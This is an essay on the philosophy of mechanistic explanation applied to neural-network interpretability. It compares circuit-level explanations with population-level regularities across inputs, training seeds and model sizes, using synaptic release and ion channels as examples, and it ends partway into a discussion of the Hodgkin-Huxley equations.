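# Mechanistic Explanation and Quantitative, Population-Level Regularities in Neural Networks

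## Mechanisms, populations and the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by identifying its internal parts and working out how they interact. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Researchers in this field usually make a claim about one network and one kind of behaviour, for example that certain components, connected in a certain way, allow the network to complete a repeated phrase.

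Much of what researchers know best about neural networks consists of numbers that hold over many cases: the average error over thousands of texts, the share of training runs that end in a certain kind of solution, or the smooth fall in error as networks get bigger. Whether explanations in terms of a network's parts can account for these numbers is partly an empirical question. It is also partly a philosophical one, because the answer depends on what a mechanism is and what one wants from an explanation. Philosophers of science have argued over both since the 1990s, very often using nerve cells as their example.

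### Mechanisms and causes

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives a much-discussed definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as cells and molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding, opening and diffusing.

Machamer and colleagues' standard example is how a signal passes from one nerve cell to the next. When an electrical pulse, the action potential, reaches the end of the first cell, channels in the cell's membrane open and calcium flows in. The calcium causes vesicles, small sacs filled with a signalling chemical called a neurotransmitter, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the narrow gap between the cells. The neurotransmitter diffuses across the gap, binds to receptors on the second cell and changes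 that cell's voltage. The parts have to be in the right places and the steps have to happen in the right order. For Machamer and colleagues, describing all this with no missing steps explains how the signal gets across, and this is what philosophers mean by a mechanistic explanation.

Later definitions are broader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers have settled on a minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". This definition omits the word "regular", so it includes mechanisms that work only once or occasionally, though philosophers still dispute how regular a mechanism must be. A mechanism also need not be deterministic, since chance may affect any of its steps.

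Two features of the minimal definition matter for neural networks. First, a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and the choice of phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. The release of neurotransmitter after one pulse and the average amount released over a thousand pulses are different phenomena, and the same description may not explain both. Second, "responsible for" is vague and covers two relations that the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished in 1984. An etiological explanation gives the history that led to something. For example, a balloon expanded because someone heated it. A constitutive explanation gives the underlying workings, which in this case are the gas molecules inside the balloon moving faster and hitting the skin harder.

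The links between the parts of a mechanism are causal, and work on neural networks mostly relies on an interventionist idea of cause. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defines X as a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. The intervention has to be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls "surgical", meaning that it can change Y only by a route that runs through X. For example, a falling barometer goes with a coming storm because both depend on air pressure, but pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm.

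The clause about probability distributions applies to many synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* reports that a pulse at these synapses may release no neurotransmitter, and that how often this happens varies with the concentration of calcium outside the cell. An experimenter who alters the calcium therefore intervenes on a cause of release, and the intervention changes the frequency of release, which can be observed only over many pulses.

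### Tokens and types

Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* starts with a note on which a parent has written "remember" once and "homework" three times. The note contains four words if we count tokens, which are the particular inscriptions, and two if we count types. Some truths concern only types. For example, the claim that pain is common after surgery is about pain as a type, since no single pain is common.

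A token mechanism is one particular case, such as this synapse releasing its neurotransmitter now, or this arrangement of components in this network. A type is a class of such cases. Textbook explanations in biology are nearly always about types. Krickel points out in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* that the account of neurotransmitter release is meant to cover release in general, not one occurrence. But in her view only tokens cause anything, so what makes the general explanation true must lie in the particular cases and how they relate to one another.

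This causes trouble because the cases are not all alike. According to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, the chance that a pulse releases neurotransmitter is between 0.2 and 0.8 at synapses in the central nervous system, and experiments in living animals put it towards the low end. If ten pulses arrive at a cell at about the same time, typically two to eight of them cause a release, though the count on any one trial may be anything from zero to ten. The steps from calcium to vesicle form the same type of mechanism at all these synapses, but a diagram of those steps doesn't show how often the sequence runs to completion.

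### Inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training stops. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. Before training, designers choose the number of layers, the number of units (often called neurons) in each, how the units connect, the learning procedure and the loss. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, stress that interpretability researchers want to find the structure that emerges in training, which no designer specified, rather than any of these design choices.

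The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's output was. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word of a text, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that they gave to the word that actually came. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one tenth 2.30. Training changes the weights step by step so as to lower the average. It starts from random weights and usually takes the training texts in random order, and a single number, the seed, fixes these random choices. The same recipe with a different seed yields a different network. (Engineers also say "token" for the word-pieces that a language model takes in; that usage has nothing to do with the philosophers' distinction.)

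A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers often look for features as directions in activation space, meaning patterns across many units, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. An attention head is a component that, at each position in the text, gives weight to certain earlier positions and copies information from them. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one computation. Researchers call a circuit faithful to the extent that it reproduces, on its own, what the full network does on a given task.

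*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses the best-known example of a mechanistic explanation. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model predicts B. It can do this using induction heads. Some attention heads locate an earlier A, and they work with others that attend to the token that followed it.

Two kinds of intervention test such a claim. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the prediction of B gets worse. In patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Suppose the second input is CBCBA. It contains no earlier A, so little in it favors B as the next letter. If B becomes likely once the researcher copies in a head's output from the ABABA run, that output carries information the network uses to predict B.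 Decoding information from activations would not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond uses the word.

Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of "mechanistic" among interpretability researchers, some of which describe a community more than a method. The narrowest technical use, which connects with the philosophers' debate, requires research to find causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's internal states. Some researchers go further and ask for the whole causal path. By that standard, induction heads are only one component of an explanation, which would also have to cover how the network recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern.

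### Three populations

In statistics, a population is a collection of cases that one can count and average over. A population-level regularity is a quantitative pattern in such a collection that no single case displays. The study of neural networks involves at least three such populations.

When one network's weights are fixed and the text varies, the population consists of inputs. The usual regularity is an average, such as the mean loss over a large body of text or the share of repeated sequences that the network continues correctly. If the network continues 94 out of 100 sequences correctly, the figure of 94 per cent describes the whole set, because each sequence is continued either correctly or incorrectly.

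If we fix the training recipe and vary the random seed, the population consists of training runs. Networks from the same recipe often reach nearly the same average loss but differ, sometimes widely, on inputs unlike those they trained on. The regularity is a frequency or a distribution, such as the fraction of seeds that produce a network that still does the task when sentences are longer than any in the training data.

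In the remaining case, the population consists of models of different sizes. Over a wide range, loss falls with size along a curve to which each model contributes one point. Researchers describe this curve with a scaling law, commonly of the form L = E + A/N^α, where N is the number of weights and E, A and α are constants fitted to the measurements. With α at 0.1, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the part of the loss above E by 0.79, whatever the starting size.

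Neuroscientists often use "population" differently, to mean a group of cells within one brain, as when they say that a population of neurons encodes the direction of a movement. The counterpart in an artificial network would be the units whose joint activity represents a feature. Describing such a group within a single network is ordinary mechanistic work and has no special bearing on averages over inputs, runs or models.

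### Four things to explain

"Explaining a regularity" can mean several things, and nerve cells are useful for distinguishing them because the relevant quantities have been measured. The junction between a frog's nerve and muscle has about 600 release zones with 20 to 40 vesicles docked at each, or 12,000 to 24,000 vesicles in total. According to *Microphysiological Modeling of the Structure and Function of Neuromuscular Transmitter Release Sites*, one pulse empties about 200 to 500 of them, with an average of 415. The chance that a given vesicle releases its contents is about 0.022 per pulse.

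One may ask why the muscle gets a dependable signal when nearly every vesicle fails to release its neurotransmitter. There are thousands of vesicles, so even though each has only a small chance of release, together they release more neurotransmitter than a contraction needs.

A more demanding request is to explain the functional form. In the classical binomial model, each of n vesicles releases with the same probability p, independently of the rest. The average number released is then np, and the probability that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. These formulas follow from independence and equal probabilities. They would still hold if something other than calcium triggered release, so little of the mechanism's detail is needed to explain them.

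The binomial model doesn't explain why p is 0.022 rather than 0.2, because it takes p as given. In the frog's case, p comes from dividing the average count by the number of vesicles, so multiplying p by the number of vesicles just returns the average count without explaining it. Explaining the value of p would require details such as how much calcium enters and how the vesicles respond to it, which are hard to determine. Release probability varies widely even among synapses of a single nerve fibre, and *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy by Variable Ca2+ Influx* describes what sets it at small central synapses as largely unknown.

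Finally, if 18,000 vesicles were each released independently with probability 0.022, the number released per pulse would have a standard deviation of about 20, and almost every pulse would release between 340 and 460. The reported range is much wider than chance within one fixed mechanism could produce, so something must differ between the cases, perhaps the number of docked vesicles or the release probability itself.

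The same kinds of questions can be asked about a scaling law: why loss falls with size at all, why it falls as a power law and not exponentially, why the exponent is 0.1 and not 0.3, or why individual models lie as close to the curve as they do. An explanation can answer one of these questions without answering the others, and much of the disagreement over what mechanisms can explain probably comes from people having different questions in mind.

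### What one circuit leaves open

The question is whether mechanisms inside networks can explain regularities across inputs, training runs and models of different sizes, and whether they explain the regularities' existence, form, values or spread.

Suppose researchers have found a circuit in one network and tested it thoroughly. The circuit comes closest to explaining regularities across inputs, since every input passes through that same network. But the average also depends on which inputs there are. Say the network predicts the next word correctly in 98 per cent of the places where the induction circuit applies and in 10 per cent of the others. If the circuit applies in 30 per cent of places, overall accuracy is about 36 per cent. In a body of text where it applies in 60 per cent of places, accuracy is about 63 per cent. The circuit is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from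 the text, and no intervention on the network's components would reveal it. Philosophers of mechanism call this kind of average an aggregate, meaning a simple sum over cases that do not interact, whereas the parts of a mechanism must interact.

The gap between mechanisms and population-level regularities is wider when the population is a set of training runs. A circuit gives a constitutive explanation of what one network does. If 30 of 100 seeds lead to that circuit, why they do is an etiological question about training, and the finished network shows only the outcome. To count the 30, researchers also need a rule for when circuits in two different networks are of the same type, and the count depends on how strict that rule is.

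A complete account of one model's circuits would at best explain that model's loss, and a single loss value does not determine how loss changes with model size. To explain a scaling law's exponent in terms of circuits, researchers would have to show how circuits change as models grow (whether there are more of them, better ones, or different ones) and how much each change reduces the loss.

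## How regular a mechanism must be

If a circuit forms in 30 of 100 training runs, a researcher who tests it in one of those 30 networks has found out how that network works, whatever the other 70 do. It is less clear that she has explained how networks of this kind do the task in general. The circuit's frequency would matter to Machamer and colleagues, who include regularity in their definition of a mechanism and say that mechanisms work "always or for the most part in the same way under the same conditions".

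They had practical reasons for this, and Krickel collects similar ones from later writers. Benjamin Barros holds that explanations cannot yield predictions without some regularity, and Lane DesAutels holds that we could not plan interventions around irregular mechanisms. A doctor who prescribes a drug relies on the patient's cells doing roughly what other patients' cells did. The words "for the most part" are a problem, though, because some of the best-understood mechanisms in biology fail most of the time.

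### Causes that usually fail

Bogen (2005), in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations*, objected that a cause can produce an effect without producing it regularly. The standard example is neurotransmitter release. At many synapses, most pulses release no neurotransmitter, but nobody concludes from this that the textbook account is false or that calcium doesn't cause the releases that do occur.

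A defender of regularity can reply that the failures only show how much we don't know. A complete description would include whatever blocks release, and the mechanism it described would always work. In a passage that Krickel quotes, Bogen calls this "an article of faith". The evidence doesn't rule out that some causes operate irregularly however closely we look, and he thinks an account of causal explanation should leave room for them.

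Elizabeth Anscombe presented the idea behind the objection in a 1970 lecture, and Bogen (2008) defends it in *Causally productive activities*. If a wind blows down a tent, the wind produced the collapse, whether or not winds like this one always flatten tents like this one. There can also be regularity without production. In an example of Wesley Salmon's, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Men who take the pills never become pregnant, but the pills prevent nothing in Jones's case because he has no ovaries or eggs for them to act on. Bogen thinks we have to look at what the particular things involved can do and did to find out whether one produced another.

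Interpretability researchers do something close to this when they ablate a component and see the network's prediction get worse. They learn what the component contributes in that network without needing to study a second network.

The possibility of irreducible chance, on the other hand, matters little for artificial networks. Once training has fixed the weights, the same input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and a run with the same seed makes the same random choices. So when a circuit fails to form, or forms and doesn't work, something about the run or the input accounts for the failure. Researchers may still be unable to identify it. Knowing the seed doesn't explain the failure, and they may never find a description of the failures that is shorter than a list of them, in which case the circuit is, for their purposes, about as irregular as a synapse.

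### Mechanisms that work once

According to Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, some mechanisms operate only once. His example is the death of the French critic Roland Barthes, who was hit by a laundry truck in Paris in 1980 while walking home from a lunch with François Mitterrand. The parts include Barthes, the other guests, the stoplights and the truck. Had the timing been slightly different, Barthes would have lived. Glennan calls this kind of mechanism "ephemeral" because the arrangement of its parts, which may come about through chance or outside factors, is short-lived and isn't one of many instances of the same type.

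For one-off mechanisms, Glennan drops the regularity requirement only for the arrangement of the parts. He still requires that the interactions between parts follow generalisations about how a change in one thing changes another. We know that the truck's momentum mattered to Barthes's injuries, and not the name painted on its side, because we know what happens when heavy vehicles hit people. These generalisations can have exceptions. For example, regiments typically march when generals order them to, but they may not if the message is garbled or the soldiers mutiny.

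Glennan thinks there is little explanation where no such generalisation exists. He holds that a good narrative shows that the outcome was likely or necessary once the circumstances were in place. By that standard, even a true account of a single release at a synapse where most pulses fail explains rather little. Bogen would say that the account explains the release perfectly well, since it describes what produced it. Both agree that a mechanism may operate only once, but they disagree about whether an improbable outcome has a satisfactory explanation.

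How ephemeral a mechanism is also depends on how finely we describe it. Glennan points out that the outbreak of the First World War, described as the particular conflict that began on a particular date, depended on the chance events around one assassination. Described as a war between Europe's great powers, it may have been the expected product of a stable system of alliances and armies. Similarly, two training runs with different seeds practically never arrive at the same weights, so a circuit recurs only if we describe it in less than full detail.

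As Krickel (2018) argues in *Types of Mechanisms*, a one-off mechanism cannot explain something that happens in general, because it occurred only once. Nor can a one-off mechanism fail in the way that the release mechanism fails. A truck that just misses a pedestrian, for example, is not a failed instance of the mechanism that killed Barthes. To say that the release mechanism failed on a particular pulse, we have to recognise what happened as an instance of that mechanism even though it released nothing, and this requires a type of mechanism whose instances don't all succeed.

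If researchers counting circuits identify each one by the behaviour it produces, every circuit will succeed every time by definition. They can discover that a circuit sometimes fails only if they identify it some other way, for example by which heads it contains and what those heads attend to.

### Andersen's kinds of regularity

Andersen (2011), in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, defends the requirement by broadening it. She treats mechanisms as a model of scientific explanation, not as a theory of causation, so she can grant that a single improbable release has a cause. But she argues that scientists rarely ask about single releases. They want to know what happens when neurons fire, and why, and a mechanism can explain this only if it operates regularly. Regularity also helps distinguish a mechanism from the other causal processes around it. In *Mechanisms,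 Laws, and Regularities* (2011), she argues that stable regularities are necessary for explanation by both mechanisms and laws.

Andersen uses "regularity" to mean repeated occurrence in the actual world, not what would happen if the circumstances recurred. According to Krickel, Andersen counts even a mechanism that usually fails as regular if it succeeds in a consistent percentage of cases, or if, whenever it fails, one can identify what interfered. Krickel calls the first case frequented regularity and the second interrupted regularity.

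Andersen also distinguishes four places where a mechanism can be more or less regular. The table applies her scheme to the synapse and, by extension, to the induction circuit that completes ABABA with B.

| Where the regularity lies | At a synapse | In an induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The input occurs | How often a pulse arrives | How often a text contains a repeated sequence |
| The input triggers the mechanism | How often a pulse opens the calcium channels | How often the heads that look for an earlier A respond to one |
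| One component acts on the next | How often the calcium makes a vesicle fuse | How often the other heads pick up the token that followed it |
| The mechanism brings about the phenomenon | How often the sequence ends in release | How often the circuit's output makes the network predict B |

Where a mechanism fails can matter as much as how often it fails. Suppose that at one synapse, 9 pulses in 10 open the calcium channels, and the calcium then makes a vesicle fuse 3 times in 10. The synapse releases neurotransmitter on 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent, of pulses. At a second synapse, the channels open on 3 pulses in 10 and a vesicle then fuses 9 times in 10, so the release rate is also 27 per cent. A drug that made the channels open on every pulse would raise the rate to 30 per cent at the first synapse and 90 per cent at the second. Someone who knew only that both synapses consistently release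 neurotransmitter on 27 per cent of pulses could not have predicted this difference.

The arithmetic also shows one way a mechanism can explain a rate. The overall rate follows from the rates of the stages, as long as each stage's rate is conditional on the stage before it. But the stage rates are themselves measured, not explained, and explaining one of them requires dividing that stage into smaller steps and measuring those.

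### Krickel's objections and her two comparisons

Krickel agrees that general explanation needs some kind of regularity, but she doesn't think Andersen has found the right kind. Success rates need not be consistent, and she cites a review by Tiago Branco and Kevin Staras, who found that the release probabilities of single terminals can differ within one connection and change over time. Biologists have not given up the explanation of release because of this variation. Consistency is also not enough, because a rate of zero is perfectly consistent, so everything that never causes a phenomenon would count as regular with respect to it.

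A minimum success rate would exclude those cases, but Krickel sees no way to choose one that isn't arbitrary. If more than half of a mechanism's instances must succeed, a mechanism that succeeds 51 per cent of the time explains its phenomenon and one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time doesn't, and it is hard to say why the truth of an explanation should depend on that difference. If the minimum is low enough to include a mechanism that brings about something in 5 per cent of cases, it is unclear why the mechanism explains that and not whatever it does in the other 95 per cent.

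In Krickel's view, identifying the interfering factors would be enough where scientists can do it. They usually can't, and they accept the explanation anyway. For example, the accepted explanation of cancer is that damage to a cell's DNA can lead to abnormal cell division and eventually to cancer, although the process usually stops before cancer develops and nobody knows exactly why. Requiring scientists to identify these factors also assumes that some factor causes each failure, which Bogen called an article of faith.

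Krickel's own proposal starts from the phenomenon and works backwards. Most people with syphilis never get paresis, a brain disease that syphilis can cause, but everyone with paresis has syphilis, and that seems to be why we accept syphilis as the explanation. She calls this pattern reverse regularity. Physicians depend on it when they reason from a symptom to its cause.

To demand that every case of the phenomenon come from the mechanism would be too strict, however. Dizziness can come from a sudden fall in blood pressure, a disorder of the inner ear, a sedative or too much alcohol, and probably no single cause accounts for most cases. Krickel therefore replaces both the "all" and the threshold with comparisons. Write fr(M→P | M) for the share of the instances of mechanism M that bring about phenomenon P, and fr(M→P | P) for the share of the instances of P that M brings about. Her two conditions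 are then:

- **Comparative regularity:** fr(M→P | M) > fr(M→P′ | M) for every other type of phenomenon P′.
- **Comparative reverse regularity:** fr(M→P | P) > fr(M′→P | P) for every other type of mechanism or causal sequence M′.

M explains P if and only if comparative regularity, comparative reverse regularity, or both hold. The arrow stands for bringing about, so cases in which M and P merely occur together, like Jones's pills and his not being pregnant, don't count. Neither condition requires a minimum degree of regularity. If comparative regularity holds, M would explain nothing else better than it explains P. If comparative reverse regularity holds, nothing explains P better than M does. This is Krickel's answer to the question of why regularity should make an explanation true, which she thinks Andersen left open.

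For cancer, the reverse condition holds because no other type of cause produces more cancers. The forward condition fails because when the process doesn't end in cancer, it tends to end in one other type of outcome, which researchers call occult cancer.

Krickel thinks that neurotransmitter release meets both conditions, but the forward one is doubtful. It holds only if the failures don't form a single type, and they arguably do, since no release occurs in any of them. At a synapse where most pulses fail, non-release is the more common outcome. The mechanism still explains release, because nearly all release comes from it, but whether it meets the forward condition seems to depend a good deal on how one sorts the failures.

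An obvious objection to the reverse condition is that only one type of mechanism can be the most common source of a phenomenon. When different mechanisms produce the same phenomenon, which philosophers call multiple realisation, there should be more than one true explanation. For example, insects see with compound eyes, while many other animals have different kinds of eye. If most seeing animals are insects, the other kinds fail the reverse comparison, but it would be absurd to deny that they explain vision. Krickel replies that multiple realisation typically involves different contexts, with a different mechanism responsible in each, so the comparison should be made within one context, such as among insects or among mammals. She treats one mechanism with two effects in the same way. The same proteins carry out both the normal copying of DNA and an abnormal repeat copying, but the abnormal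 copying happens only in abnormal surroundings.

Krickel recognises that contexts need independent criteria. If we could define a context as "the cases in which M is at work", every mechanism would count as regular. Species meet this condition because biologists can identify an insect without examining how its eyes work. For neural networks, the architecture or the training data might serve as contexts, since researchers know both before they look for any circuit. The seed could not serve as one, because each seed picks out a single run, and whatever mechanism that run contains would automatically count as regular.

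She also accepts that how scientists sort mechanisms and phenomena into types depends partly on what they want to explain and what their methods let them investigate. Whether M explains P therefore also depends on their aims and methods.

### One hundred training runs

An invented example shows how the conditions apply to neural networks. Researchers train 100 networks from one recipe with different seeds, and 20 of them form a circuit A, identified by its structure. Of those 20 networks, 8 show behaviour P and the other 12 show a different behaviour Q. Two networks without A also show P. The researchers ablate A in each of the 20 networks and confirm that A produces whichever behaviour the network shows.

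| | Show P | Don't show P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A forms | 8 | 12 (all show Q) | 20 |
| Circuit A doesn't form | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| All runs | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A produces P in 8 of 20 cases and Q in the other 12, so the forward condition fails for P. But 8 of the 10 cases of P come from A, and no other circuit can account for more than 2, so the reverse condition holds. On Krickel's account, A therefore explains P, even though A usually produces Q and most networks never form A.

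The forward result depends on treating Q as one behaviour. If researchers looked more closely and found that six of the 12 networks were doing one thing and six another, P would become A's most common effect and the forward condition would hold as well, even though nothing inside any network had changed.

The overall rate of P is 10 in 100, or 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1, where 0.2 is the share of runs that form A, 0.4 is the share of those that show P, and 0.025 is the share of the remaining runs that show P anyway. Krickel's conditions compare frequencies like these but don't provide their values. Suppose a second recipe forms A in 60 runs out of 100 and leaves the other two shares unchanged. Then 24 runs show P by way of A and one shows it without A, so P is two and a half times as common as before. The forward condition still fails, since 24 of the runs with A show P and 36 don't, and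 the reverse condition still holds, since 24 of the 25 runs with P have A.

The rate can also affect whether A explains P at all. Suppose a third recipe forms A in only five runs, two of which show P and three Q, while three other runs reach P through a single rival circuit. A now fails both conditions and no longer explains P, although A works in the networks that contain it exactly as it did under the first recipe. The reverse condition therefore depends on how common A and its rivals are, which is a fact about training that nobody could learn by examining the circuit. One could reasonably treat the third recipe as a different context and judge it separately, but the verdict would still change because of training and not because of anything A does.

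When A does satisfy the requirement, the researchers have a general explanation: networks from this recipe that show P do so mainly because of A. Franklin-Hall (2016) observes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that a mechanistic model explains a regularity if it applies to all the systems that produce the regularity's instances, and that it must be somewhat abstract to do so. A description of A loose enough to fit all eight networks meets this condition for the cases of P that A produces.

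The rate of P, 10 runs in 100, is a fact about all 100 runs, including the 80 that have no A and so fall outside a model of A. The 100 runs share a training recipe, so a model that explained the rate would have to be a model of training. It would have to show why training produces A in about one run in five and why A, once formed, leads to P only two times in five.

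## Whether laws and population-level patterns have mechanisms

Andersen and Krickel disagree about how regularly a mechanism must work. Leuridan (2010) argues in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?* that a regularity need not have a mechanism at all. He was answering Machamer and colleagues, among others, who held that biologists explain by describing mechanisms, not by citing laws of nature.

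### Laws with exceptions

Philosophers used to require a law of nature to hold everywhere and without exception, and everyone in this dispute agrees that biology has few or no such laws. Leuridan therefore borrows a weaker notion from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, the pragmatic law, which is a generalisation that people can use to predict, explain or control something. The regularity it describes needs some stability and some strength. Stability is how wide a range of conditions the regularity holds in, and strength is how closely the outcome goes with the condition.

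Even a very weak regularity can qualify. In the opening weeks of London's 1854 cholera epidemic, the physician John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied sewage-polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 among customers of a rival with clean water. Although more than 99 per cent of the houses with polluted water had no death, their death rate was 14 times higher, and a city could act on that difference without knowing how sewage causes cholera.

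Leuridan agrees that mechanisms need regularities, both in what the whole mechanism does and in what its parts do, but he denies that regularities must have mechanisms. He claims only that some regularities might be fundamental, with no underlying mechanism that produces them. He sees nothing wrong with the alternative, in which every regularity has a mechanism whose parts have mechanisms of their own, without end.

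I find Leuridan's biological example harder to set aside. Colonies of ants, bees and wasps all divide labour among their members, but this evolved separately in each group and works differently in each. For instance, genetic differences between colony members partly explain who does what, yet fire ants and honeybees differ in how much genetic variety a colony contains. Every colony has some mechanism that divides its labour, but they don't all share the same one. A biologist who describes the mechanisms one by one misses what the colonies have in common. One could object that Leuridan has lumped together several local regularities. He replies that lumping is fine if the general claim is stable and strong enough for the purpose at hand.

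### What mechanisms are supposed to replace

Andersen thinks that Leuridan conflates regularities with laws. In her view, mechanisms are an alternative to laws for explaining regularities, not a replacement for the regularities themselves. She writes that "regularities are what laws describe and what mechanisms explain". If a mechanism's parts also behave regularly, mechanisms nested inside the first can explain that regularity. For example, an account of how organisms pass on their genes relies on cells copying DNA reliably, and the copying has its own molecular mechanism.

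Andersen treats a regularity with no known mechanism as a starting point for research. Breeders could use Mendel's patterns of inheritance to predict the next generation of peas before anyone knew why the patterns held. Biologists then looked for what sustained them. Since science isn't finished, we should expect to know of many regularities whose mechanisms we haven't yet found.

This is a good answer for unknown mechanisms, but Leuridan's cases are different. A fundamental regularity would have no mechanism to find. And even if we knew exactly how every species of ant, bee and wasp divides its labour, we might still have no single mechanism for the general pattern.

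Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, find fundamental regularities conceivable, but they point out that Leuridan gives no argument that any exist, and they take no position on whether any do. They challenge him more strongly on what a pragmatic law contributes, since calling a generalisation stable means that it holds in other conditions but doesn't explain why. For example, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan expected his findings about heredity in laboratory fruit flies to apply to other organisms. Craver and Kaiser think he expected this because he believed heredity worked by similar mechanisms in those organisms.

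That reason doesn't apply to the division of labour, because the mechanisms differ. If we expect the next social insect we discover to divide its labour too, we need another reason, such as that natural selection tends to favour colonies that do. Craver and Kaiser allow for this, since they accept that the mechanisms that gave rise to a trait can justify extrapolation as well as those that underlie it. So the regularity may well have an etiological (historical) explanation even though it has no common constitutive one.

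### What a gas law explains

Leuridan recognises that a law can be a good explanation for one person and a useless one for another. In an example he takes from Carl Hempel, the slush on a sidewalk stayed liquid during a frost because someone had sprinkled it with salt. That explanation helps a passer-by who didn't know about the salt, but not the person who sprinkled it and wonders why salt melts snow.

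Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, make a similar distinction in reply to critics who say philosophers of mechanism must deny that the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, has any explanatory value. The law relates a gas's pressure p, volume V, temperature T and amount n, with R a constant, and doesn't mention molecules. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps explain the pop, because we can use it to work out how the volume would have differed if she had heated the balloon less. This is an etiological explanation, which Siegel and Craver readily accept.

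The gas law restates more precisely the fact that gases expand when heated, but it doesn't explain why they do. Siegel and Craver compare using the law as an explanation to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". To understand why gases expand, we need a constitutive explanation, in terms of their molecules.

Other laws fail even the easier test. Low tide regularly comes before high tide but doesn't cause it, since both depend on the position of the moon. A law that states only this correlation explains neither a particular high tide nor why tides alternate.

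I think the distinction removes much of the disagreement about whether laws explain, but it leaves unclear what a constitutive explanation of a population-level regularity looks like. The molecules of an ideal gas exert no forces on one another at a distance, and the pressure is the sum of their separate impacts. Adding up these impacts surely explains the pressure in terms of the gas's parts, but it involves little of the organisation that philosophers of mechanism emphasise.

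### A steady current from random channels

The currents in nerve cells show this more clearly, because the arithmetic is simple. An ion channel is a protein with a pore that lets charged atoms through a cell's membrane when the pore is open. Each channel switches at random between open and shut. The current across the membrane is the sum of the currents through all the open channels.

The binomial model of vesicle release fits channels as well. If a membrane has N channels, each open with probability p at a given moment, independently of the others, the mean number open is Np. To find the spread, count an open channel as 1 and a shut one as 0, which gives each channel a variance of p(1 − p). Means always add up, but variances do so only if the channels are independent, in which case the variance of the total is Np(1 − p), and the standard deviation is the square root of that. With p = 0.3,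 this gives:

| Number of channels | Mean number open | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.4 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 14 | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 145 | 0.48% |

The mean current grows in proportion to the number of channels, N, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of N, so the current becomes steadier relative to its mean as N rises. No single channel passes a steady 30 per cent of its maximum current.

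Leuridan argued that if every part of a mechanism behaved completely at random, unaffected by the other parts and by its own past, the whole would be very unlikely to behave regularly. Craver and Kaiser replied that it might still behave regularly by chance. The channels support a much stronger reply, because with 1,000 of them, the number open at a given moment lies between 250 and 350 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

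Leuridan can reply that a channel that opens with a fixed probability of 0.3 is already regular, because he counts a fixed probability as a regularity. Craver and Kaiser object that on this usage even a mechanism that works one time in a million is regular. Their objection is fair, but Leuridan is right that something about the parts has to stay fixed. If the opening probabilities of all the channels drifted together, the total current would drift too, however many channels there were.

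The steadiness of the current also depends heavily on the channels being independent. If any two channels have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. With ρ at only 0.01, 1,000 channels give 300 ± 48 instead of 300 ± 14. With 100,000 channels the standard deviation is still about 15 per cent of the mean, and adding more hardly reduces it. The correlation changes neither the mean nor the behaviour of each channel taken alone, so a researcher who recorded from one channel at a time could describe all 100,000 perfectly and still get the steadiness of the current wrong by a factor of 30.

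In a living nerve cell, channels affect one another through the voltage across the membrane. Current through open channels changes the voltage, which changes the chance that others open. At best, the channels are independent at a given voltage. Experimenters can hold the voltage fixed with an electronic circuit called a voltage clamp, and the current is then a sum over parts that don't influence each other. Without the clamp, the interaction between channels produces an action potential, a standard example of a phenomenon with a mechanism.

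The mean also gives little information about the parts. A mean of 300 open channels could come from 1,000 channels that are each open 30 per cent of the time or from 500 that are each open 60 per cent of the time. The spread would be plus or minus 14 in the first case and 11 in the second, so two membranes with the same average current can differ in a way that shows up only in the fluctuations.

### Whether the Hodgkin-Huxley equations explain

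In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential in a giant nerve fibre of the squid. Its main equation is

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L).

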